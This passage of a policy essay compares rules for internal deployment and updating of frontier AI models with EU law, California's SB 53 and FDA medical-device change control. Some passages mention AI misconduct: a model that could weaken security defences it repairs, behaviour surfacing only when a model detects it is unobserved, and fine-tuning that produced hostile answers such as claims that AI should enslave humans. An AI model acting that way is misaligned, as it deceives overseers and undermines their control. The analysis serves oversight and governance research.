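- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses for scientific research and nothing else. Pistillo reads this narrowly. A model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw in order to study it could qualify. A model that helps to develop commercial products could not, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product research.
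- Article 2(8), the exclusion for research and testing before release, ends in Pistillo's view at the first deployment of any kind, including an internal one. A developer would reply that a model is still in development until it reaches customers. For models, that dispute leads back to Recital 97.

The voluntary Code of Practice is clearer about models that will eventually reach the EU market. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. They must also tell the AI Office how they have used the model, including in developing other models. But that information is due with the Model Report, when the model reaches the market, which may be months after the internal use. Unless Pistillo is right, the report may never be due for a model that never reaches the market.

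### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a set level of a dangerous ability, whatever the developer plans to do with it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 fits the second rule because it came during training, which no definition of deployment covers.

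Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for how well a model can do AI research. In the 2025 policies that Pistillo examined, Anthropic had one level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and another for one that could dramatically accelerate progress. Google DeepMind also had two levels, and at the higher one a model could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews, which had previously covered external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds.

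Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has crossed such a line. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 for one indicator from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By late November Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

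A capability trigger can't work alone, because a developer learns that a model has reached the threshold only by testing it. Some other event has to prompt the test. The start of internal use is a natural choice, and a company can look up its date.

### Waiting periods for new checkpoints

Several proposals from November and December 2026 would make developers wait before using a new model internally. The most detailed comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It would work like this:

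1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each one it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. It identifies the checkpoint without revealing it.
2. The developer tests the checkpoint for a minimum number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. It may keep training the model during the wait.
3. Once the period ends, staff may use that checkpoint for other work.

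The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. That baseline is well chosen because small improvements add up until they trigger a wait. If developers compared each model only with the one just before it, they could avoid every wait by improving in small steps. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a model is covered, and faces a penalty if that judgement later turns out to be wrong.

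The hash fixes when the wait starts, but even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash. So repairing a fault found on day 8 would restart the 10-day wait, unless the rule accepted tests on a sufficiently similar checkpoint.

Amodei's narrower proposal would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, initially for 60 to 90 days, but would allow other internal work immediately. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This gives evaluators two weeks before the model can influence its successor. It doesn't prevent an employee from misusing the model on its first day, or the model from misbehaving during work other than research.

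Amodei mainly wants the wait to slow AI's self-improvement, but it would probably do so only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is weak confirmation. Even if the wait does little to slow the industry, it may be long enough to test a checkpoint.

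A related idea is a freeze, which bars models above a set capability from AI research altogether. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare freezes and waits with a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, and slightly prefer the cap.

### Allowing only public models in internal research

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their internal research, so that outsiders could see what was speeding up that research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and would require 90 days of public use before a model could be used to build its successor. Public use of a safeguarded version would count, so Anthropic could use Mythos in research if Fable, its safeguarded version, had been public for 90 days.

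Public release and internal use pose different risks. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try to trick it into helping with a weapon. Inside the company, the users are vetted employees, and the greater worry is the model's own conduct. A model could be safe in one setting and not in the other, which weakens Patel's argument that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it certainly can't trust the model to build the next one. Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, in which case 90 days of public use would reveal little about how it behaves as a researcher.

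The rule would also give developers an incentive to decide that a model is safe to release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. Under Brinton's rule, the company would then have lost the use of its best model in research.

Both proposals also depend on what counts as a public release. The table shows how the waiting rules apply to the invented release, assuming the developer files its hash on day 0 and staff would otherwise start using it on day 5.

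| Rule | Ordinary internal work | Research on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| annawang, 10 days | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| annawang, 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | Day 5 | Day 14 |
| Amodei, 60 days | Day 5 | Day 60 |
| Brinton | Day 5 | Day 60 or 100 |
| Patel | Day 5 | Day 150 or 190 |

The earlier dates for Brinton and Patel apply if the experimental release counts as public, and the later dates apply if only general availability does. This time the developer would want the experimental release to count. A 90-day wait that applied only to internal use would also, oddly, let partner firms use the model from day 40, before most of the developer's own staff. A wait that long should cover external access as well.

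### Costs, security work and enforcement

Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't wait. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable came about ten weeks apart, and at that pace a 90-day wait could leave researchers using a model that customers had already replaced. The wait would also keep the best models from safety researchers unless the rule exempted them, though much safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

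A rule against all internal use would also block security work. Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for years, and such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from using it to protect the weights. annawang's proposal lets the auditor release one named checkpoint in an emergency to deal with a specific incident, but routine searches for flaws wouldn't qualify. A broader exemption would be risky, because a model that repairs a company's defences is well placed to weaken them. One compromise would be to let a new model read code and report flaws during the wait, while people or an older model write the repairs.

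A law on internal use is harder to enforce than one on public releases, which customers can see. An auditor with a list of hashes knows which checkpoints the developer has declared, but not what staff are doing with them or whether others exist. Checking would require usage logs from the company's own servers, someone on site to inspect them, and protection for employees who report violations. Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. Without such access, regulators would have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

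Some testing looks much like use. OpenAI discovered new kinds of failure only after staff gave a model long-running tasks, and a strict ban on internal work would have delayed that discovery. But a developer could abuse an exemption for testing by calling a whole department's daily work a trial. Limits on what the model can access would be easier to check than the purpose of each task. Before the evaluation, a small group could try the model on realistic work in a sealed copy of the company's systems, with full logging and no way for its output to reach real products or training runs. The developer would have to finish the dangerous-capability and misbehaviour tests before giving the model access to the real systems.

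## Model updates and medical-device change control

If a model has to pass an evaluation gate only once, before internal use or before release, the developer can later replace the tested checkpoint without passing the gate again. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was the name of both the checkpoint described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card and the stronger one that Britain's AI Security Institute tested in May. A developer could even pass the gate with a weak version and add the dangerous abilities a week later.

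### Changes that keep the same name

Developers can alter a released model's risks in at least seven ways without renaming it:

- *Further training* can raise a dangerous ability or weaken the model's refusals, and the effects are hard to predict. Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its coding and made its competition mathematics worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that spring because it had made the model too flattering.
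- *New tools* let a model act on what it knows. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run code.
- *A longer context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets it work through a larger body of code. It also gives an attacker more room for text designed to wear down its refusals.
- *More computing time per answer* often makes the same weights more capable.
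- *Weaker safeguards* expose abilities that were there all along. A developer can weaken them by editing a filter or the system prompt.
- *Fine-tuning access* lets customers train their own copies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, stripped the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.
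- *A wider user group* changes nothing about the model. But if the developer judged a release safe because it had vetted the users, that judgement no longer holds once anyone can sign up.

Of the changes on this list, only further training alters the weights that the developer itself offers, so a rule triggered by new weights would miss most of them.

### State law and the developer's own threshold

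Under California's SB 53, *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but the section requires a large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Like the rest of the framework, the criterion binds the developer only to the extent that it is precise. The developer can also change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller developers don't have to publish a criterion, but they too must report on substantially modified models.

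Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, later training counts towards the law's computing threshold, but that doesn't determine when a model the law already covers needs a new report.

A court might look to an older California law on training data. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, that law also applies to each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system, defined as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. That definition would cover many routine updates. A developer would reply that SB 53 deliberately left the choice to the developer's own framework.

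New York's amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. It requires a report on a "substantially modified version" and leaves the large developer to explain how it identifies one. New York may eventually be stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the state's new AI office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting requirements. The office might therefore be able to set a threshold without new legislation.

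### Criteria in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers later changes in two main situations. One is a significant change in the conditions of release, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. The other is an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

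The criterion for incremental updates is close to circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned or compressed from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase. Yet OpenAI also writes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training" as before, which is a reason to test small updates more often.

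OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under SB 53, is no more precise. It gives examples of when OpenAI will update a safety report, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do, but sets no numerical threshold. The commitment to update reports applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both set numerical thresholds for when to re-evaluate a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed as the company's policy that November, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. That meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In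 its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The time limits are the more useful part of these rules because they apply even if the developer doesn't notice a change. Six months now seems long compared with the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Neither number accounts for a new tool, a relaxed filter or a wider user group.

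### The EU's continuous duty

The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so the European Union mostly avoids the question of when an update creates a new one. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft allowed for a provider's own modifications to create a new model, which the final version rules out. The provider must instead keep its documentation current and continue assessing systemic risk for as long as the model exists.

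The Commission sets a threshold for companies that modify another company's model. If the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, the company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. The threshold is a fraction because a given amount of additional training takes more computing power on a larger model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

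This threshold is very high. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, another company could use nearly 10²⁶ to change it, almost enough to train a frontier model by California's definition, without passing the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below it. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used would also fall below it. The guidelines describe the number as only an indication of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle pursue a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute. The FAQ makes that harder by describing the threshold as if it were fixed.

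For providers, the detailed rules on updates are in the Code of Practice. Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to update its Safety and Security Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Their examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools;
- a material change in how people use it or what it is built into;
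- a serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model;
- better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the earlier results;
- any condition that the signatory itself listed in advance as one that would defeat its case.

If the reason is a deliberate change, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. The signatory must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, training compute or user access.

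These are the strongest re-evaluation rules that now apply to frontier models, and they cover most of the seven kinds of change. They still depend on the signatory's own judgement of what is material, and the wording can become weaker when a company writes it into its own policy. Under the Code, a signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI's version allows this if the capabilities "have not materially changed", and omits propensities and affordances. The Code also states that signatories will run the lighter tests, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so.

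### When a changed medical device needs a new submission

US device regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer compares the device with one already on sale. Section 807.81(a)(3) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a new notification before the manufacturer sells a changed version in either of two cases:

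- the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example through a significant change in design, material or manufacturing process;
- the change is a major one to the device's intended use.

The word "could" means that the manufacturer can't wait for evidence of harm. A change intended as an improvement can also require a new submission. A neighbouring rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, requires the submission to include data showing that the manufacturer has considered the effects of the change.

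As with AI models, the company makes the first decision about whether a change is large enough. But the FDA has published a procedure for making it. The agency's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* sets out a sequence of questions, which run roughly as follows:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer records its reasoning and needs no new submission.
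2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control effectively? If so, the manufacturer must submit.
4. Does the change require a new or altered safeguard against a hazard that could cause significant harm? If so, it must submit.
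5. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, it must submit.

If none of these questions leads to a submission, the manufacturer considers other factors, such as changes to the core algorithm, and documents its decision. If later testing gives unexpected results, the manufacturer has to go through the questions again.

The manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared and considers all changes since then together, so small changes add up, as they do under annawang's waiting rule.

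Most of this would work for AI models. A developer that opened fine-tuning to customers would need new checks on the data they upload, so it would answer yes to question 4. A developer that added a tool for running code would probably answer yes to question 3. Question 5 is harder to answer because a general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to measure its performance.

### Predetermined change control plans

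The 510(k) rules suit devices that rarely change. In a trade guide, Chen (2026) explains that a new submission for each meaningful change to an algorithm can take months, during which patients may receive care from an outdated model. Makers of machine-learning devices therefore kept the algorithm "locked" once it was on the market, as Healthcare Dive describes.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed agreeing with manufacturers in advance on some changes to their software. One example was software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer could agree with the FDA to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and could then release that improvement without another review. If the manufacturer found that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it would have to return to the FDA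 before making that claim, because the agreement didn't cover it.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in late 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits a plan listing the intended changes with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unready product approved by promising to fix it later. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require notice if the device stops working as intended.

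The latest guidance for devices that use AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It asks for three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will carry out and test each one. This covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update.
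- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

An update that fails its tests stays off the market. The plan also has to cover what users are told about changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final version also has a section on version control. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA decides whether to authorise their plans.

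AI developers already write something similar. Under the Code of Practice, a Model Report must describe how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and what new safeguards it plans. But Samwald and colleagues treat this information as "subject to change". The AI Office doesn't authorise the plans, and they contain no pass marks.

### A plan for monthly model updates

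Suppose the developer in the invented release wants to update its model monthly after general availability on day 100. It could write a plan in the FDA's three parts. The numbers below are also invented.

*Description of modifications.* A monthly update may include:

- further fine-tuning, using up to 1% of the original training compute per update and 5% in total;
- edits to the system prompt;
- new safety filters that catch at least as many harmful requests as the old ones;
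- repairs to tools that the model already has.

*Modification protocol.* The developer freezes the candidate update and records a hash of its weights, along with the exact prompt, filters and tools. A team that didn't build the update then runs four tests. It runs the two capability tests on a version without safeguards and with the best tools available, and the other two on the product that customers will receive. The results must stay within these limits:

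| Test | Version 1.0 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 200 | 40% | 50% |
| Weapons-related biology questions answered correctly, out of 400 | 55% | 65% |
| Harmful requests that the model helps with, out of 5,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Varied conversations in which an automated audit finds deception or disregard of limits, out of 2,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Test scores are partly luck, so an update passes only if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below the limit. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the upper end is approximately *p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the limit is 50% and the first three monthly updates solve 41%, 43% and 44% of 200 hacking tasks. The upper ends are 47.8%, 49.9% and 50.9%, so the third update fails even though its score is six points below the limit. With 800 tasks, the upper end for a score of 44% would be 47.4% and the update would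 pass, so the rule gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly.

The limits are measured from version 1.0, the last version to undergo a full evaluation. If the plan instead let each update score up to two points higher than the one before, the model's score could rise from 40% to 64% in a year without any update failing.

The developer must also log every attempt. An update whose true hacking score is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer separately tested ten slightly different updates at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22%. The plan could allow two attempts a month and require the developer to send all results, including failures, to a regulator.

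*Impact assessment.* For each permitted change, the developer writes down what could go wrong and which test would detect it. Fine-tuning could improve the model's hacking, which the first test should detect, or erode its refusals, which the third should detect. The assessment should also cover combinations of changes. For example, a better filter could hide the fact that the model itself has begun to comply with harmful requests until someone got past the filter. The developer should therefore also run the third test with the filters off and set a separate limit for that run.

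Any of the following would force a full evaluation before the next update:

- a result above a limit, if the developer still wants to release that update;
- a change that isn't on the list, such as a new tool, a longer context window, more computing time per answer, fine-tuning access, published weights, relaxed safeguards or a new group of users;
- more than 5% additional training compute in total;
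- six months since the last full evaluation;
- a serious incident, or a new technique that gets much more out of the model than the tests did.

No AI law provides for a regulator to authorise such a plan, but under SB 53 a large developer could adopt one as its published criterion for "substantially modified". The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report whenever the plan required a full evaluation. The Attorney General could penalise the developer for ignoring the plan's limits, although the developer would have set those limits itself.

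### Changes that no plan lists

The main objection is that general-purpose models change in ways that nobody would think to list in advance. The manufacturer of the intensive-care software knows what its product does and can count the false alarms. A language model does thousands of things, and training it on one of them can affect the others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selection of unrelated questions, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. Anyone writing a plan for that update would probably have tested the model's code but not its answers to questions like these.

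The FDA might well reject the plan above for a related reason. It expects specific modifications, and "further fine-tuning" could mean almost anything.

A plan doesn't have to predict every effect of an update. It limits the changes a developer may make to the model, requires broad testing of the result, and sends any other kind of change to a full evaluation. Unlisted changes are therefore easy to handle. Unexpected effects of a permitted change are harder, so the fourth test uses varied conversations instead of checking only what the update was meant to improve. Such a test would have had a good chance of catching the model that Betley and colleagues produced, because its bad answers were frequent and appeared in response to ordinary questions.

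This reply works better for abilities than for behaviour. Hacking skill can be measured with hacking tasks, and a 1% change in training compute will usually change it by a modest amount. A 2,000-conversation audit would nearly always miss a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations, or only when the model detects that nobody is testing it. A full evaluation might miss it too, so this is more a reason to keep monitoring a model after release than to reject plans. The realistic alternative to a plan is also weaker than a full evaluation every month, because at present a developer can decide privately, update by update, that a change was too small to matter.

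A plan could also be useless if models improve so quickly that most updates exceed its limits. The developer would then be running full evaluations nearly every month and would press for looser limits. Loosening them might be reasonable if a test proved too sensitive. But if a model's hacking score keeps rising by ten points between evaluations, the updates aren't minor, and the old evaluation no longer describes the model customers are using.

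## Substantial equivalence between an old model and a new one

A developer that releases models every few weeks would like to evaluate one thoroughly and then argue that the next is no more dangerous. Google did something like this in 2025, when it used results from Gemini 2.0, and then from the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge later versions. The argument assumes that the old model's risks were acceptable and that the new model's are no greater. If both assumptions are true, the developer has little reason to repeat every test. US medical-device law has relied on the same argument since 1976, and its record shows how each assumption can fail.

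### The 510(k) test

In a 510(k) notification, a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) reproduces the statutory test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and one of the following must also be true:

- it has the same technological characteristics;
- it has different technological characteristics, but the manufacturer's data demonstrate that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and it does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

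Only a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features makes the characteristics "different". The data need to include clinical results only if the agency considers them necessary.

Premarket approval, the stricter route to market, requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. In a 510(k), the FDA relies partly on what it has already concluded about the predicate, and it expects more evidence as the differences grow. The manufacturer can submit again if the only problem is missing data, but if the device raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, more data won't help and the manufacturer has to use another route.

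This distinction would be useful for AI. A model that is slightly better at coding than its predecessor raises the same questions, so evaluators can reuse the old tests. A model that can work unsupervised for days raises new questions that tests for a chatbot don't cover. The "same intended use" requirement is harder to apply to general-purpose models.

A finding of equivalence also establishes less than buyers might assume. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), it "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that implies otherwise is breaking the law.

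### The record of 510(k)

The first premise was weak from the start because Congress allowed devices already on sale in May 1976 to serve as predicates, although most had never been through a federal safety review. O'Reilly (2019), who helped draft the law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that the drafters intended substantial equivalence to be temporary. It became the main route instead, and Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* puts its share at about 98% of the devices that need premarket review.

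In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. It concluded that the process could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, because the legal test is mainly whether a device is equivalent to another. It advised the FDA to design a replacement rather than repair it. It did not conclude that the devices already on sale were generally unsafe.

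Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA judged could cause serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and 8 (7%) had been exempt from review.

Critics of 510(k) often cite the 71%, but it is a share of recalls, not a recall rate. If 98% of reviewed devices come through 510(k) and both routes had the same recall rate, 510(k) devices would have made up about 99 of the 101 recalled devices that went through either route. They made up 80. On these rough figures, devices with premarket approval had about 13 times the rate of high-risk recalls. The higher rate doesn't make premarket approval worse, because it handles the most dangerous devices, but it does mean the study can't show whether 510(k)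 lets through too many bad ones.

Maisel, in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, counted 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009, or roughly 600 for each of the 80 recalls, though this denominator doesn't match the study exactly. The FDA and an industry group made a similar defence at the time, saying that thousands of patients had benefited and only a tiny fraction of products had been recalled, according to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011). But a count of recalls gives the same weight to a faulty pump in a few hospitals as to a faulty hip implant in tens of thousands of people.

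DePuy recalled its ASR metal-on-metal hip implant in 2010. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices in its ancestry. In a passage reproduced on an orthopaedics blog, Ardaugh and colleagues write that many predicates "have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness" and that doctors had stopped using some because of poor results.

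The rules allow this because they bar a predicate if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated, but not if the manufacturer just stopped selling it. At each step, a manufacturer had to show only that its device resembled earlier ones, or parts of them. Nobody had to show that the last device resembled the first, or that the first was safe. This gradual movement away from the original is called predicate drift. A single implant, chosen because it failed, can't show how often drift causes harm, but it shows how a long series of acceptable comparisons can end in a bad device.

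The best defence of 510(k) is that most new devices are modest variations on old ones. A full clinical trial of a syringe with a new grip would teach doctors very little and delay the syringe by years. Congress also never intended a shared purpose to be enough to establish equivalence, according to a committee report quoted in FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*. And premarket approval, the alternative, is less rigorous than it sounds. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that it doesn't always involve randomised trials, and wanted high-risk devices to go through both.

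Later reforms dealt with some of the weaknesses. In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). A 2012 law made it quicker to move old high-risk device types to premarket approval, and in 2016 the agency did this for metal-on-metal total hips. Since 2019, manufacturers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet performance criteria set by the FDA instead of comparing their device directly with a predicate. This last reform is the most relevant to AI, because a published criterion stays fixed as products gradually change.

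### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The closest AI rule is in the EU's Code of Practice. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets certain conditions of its own. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues set six conditions, three for each model:

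| Condition | Can the developer verify it? |
|---|---|
| The reference model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report | Yes, from dates and documents |
| The developer has sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Yes for its own models, rarely for a rival's |
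| There are no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable | Only as far as it has looked |
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm | No, this is a judgement |
| The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error | Yes, for the tests it chose |
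| There are no known differences that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other grounds to think it is | Partly |

A developer can check the last condition quite well for architecture, tools and filters, but much less easily for behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. The word "known" also gives a developer a reason not to look very hard. The Code partly counteracts this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty about the reference model, the benchmark scores and the differences between the two models.

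The first condition repeats the mistake of 1976, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify without any full assessment under the Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets the date requirement, and so does OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out without a system card. The third condition could still exclude such a model, but only if someone had evidence against it.

In one respect the Code is stricter than device law. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Recalling a medical device doesn't by itself undo the clearance of later devices that relied on it. Six months is still a long time for AI, since a developer could release two or three more models before the deadline.

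The main benefit for the developer is that it doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models can be exempt from the published summaries.

In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI gave the example of a company training three sizes of model at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Campos said that if the company demonstrates that Opus is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it will have very little left to do for them. That seems a fair description of the intention, but the developer still has to identify the smaller models' risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

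### Ten small steps or one

Predicate drift can easily happen with model versions. Suppose a hazard test measures how often a model helps with harmful requests, and version 0, which passed a full evaluation, does so 5% of the time. A rule could let each later version score up to 2 percentage points worse than either its predecessor or version 0.

| Version | Limit when compared with predecessor | Limit when compared with version 0 |
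|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 15% | 7% |
| 10 | 25% | 7% |

Over ten versions, the first rule allows a decline of up to 20 points, even if every comparison is honest and accurate, while the second allows only 2. At one version every ten weeks, ten versions would take less than two years.

The size of the test matters too. If two models each help with 5% of 500 harmful requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.7 points, so the test can't rule out that the new one is 2 points worse. A rule that required only "no significant difference" would therefore reward developers for running small tests. If the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below the limit, as in the plan for monthly updates, two models that both scored 5% would each need just over 900 requests to pass. The Code's phrase "negligible margin of error" leaves this open.

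The Code's rule on scores would prevent most drift if developers always used the same reference model. But the Code also lets them disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't clearly forbid chains of reference models. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't, so it can't be the reference for the next. This is the better reading, because the Code describes the skipped evaluation as part of the full assessment. The AI Office could clarify this in a sentence of guidance.

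Using a fixed reference model has drawbacks. The developer has to keep the old weights and rerun the old model whenever the tests improve, or it will end up comparing scores from two different tests. More capable models will also eventually fail the comparison, and they should, because a model that has clearly become better at hacking needs a full evaluation. If it passes that evaluation, it can become the new reference. The baseline therefore moves only after someone has judged the model's risk acceptable in absolute terms, which never happens when each model is compared only with its predecessor.

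### Distilled models

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student usually costs much less to run and keeps much of the teacher's ability. If the teacher has passed a full evaluation, the student seems very well suited to a lighter one.

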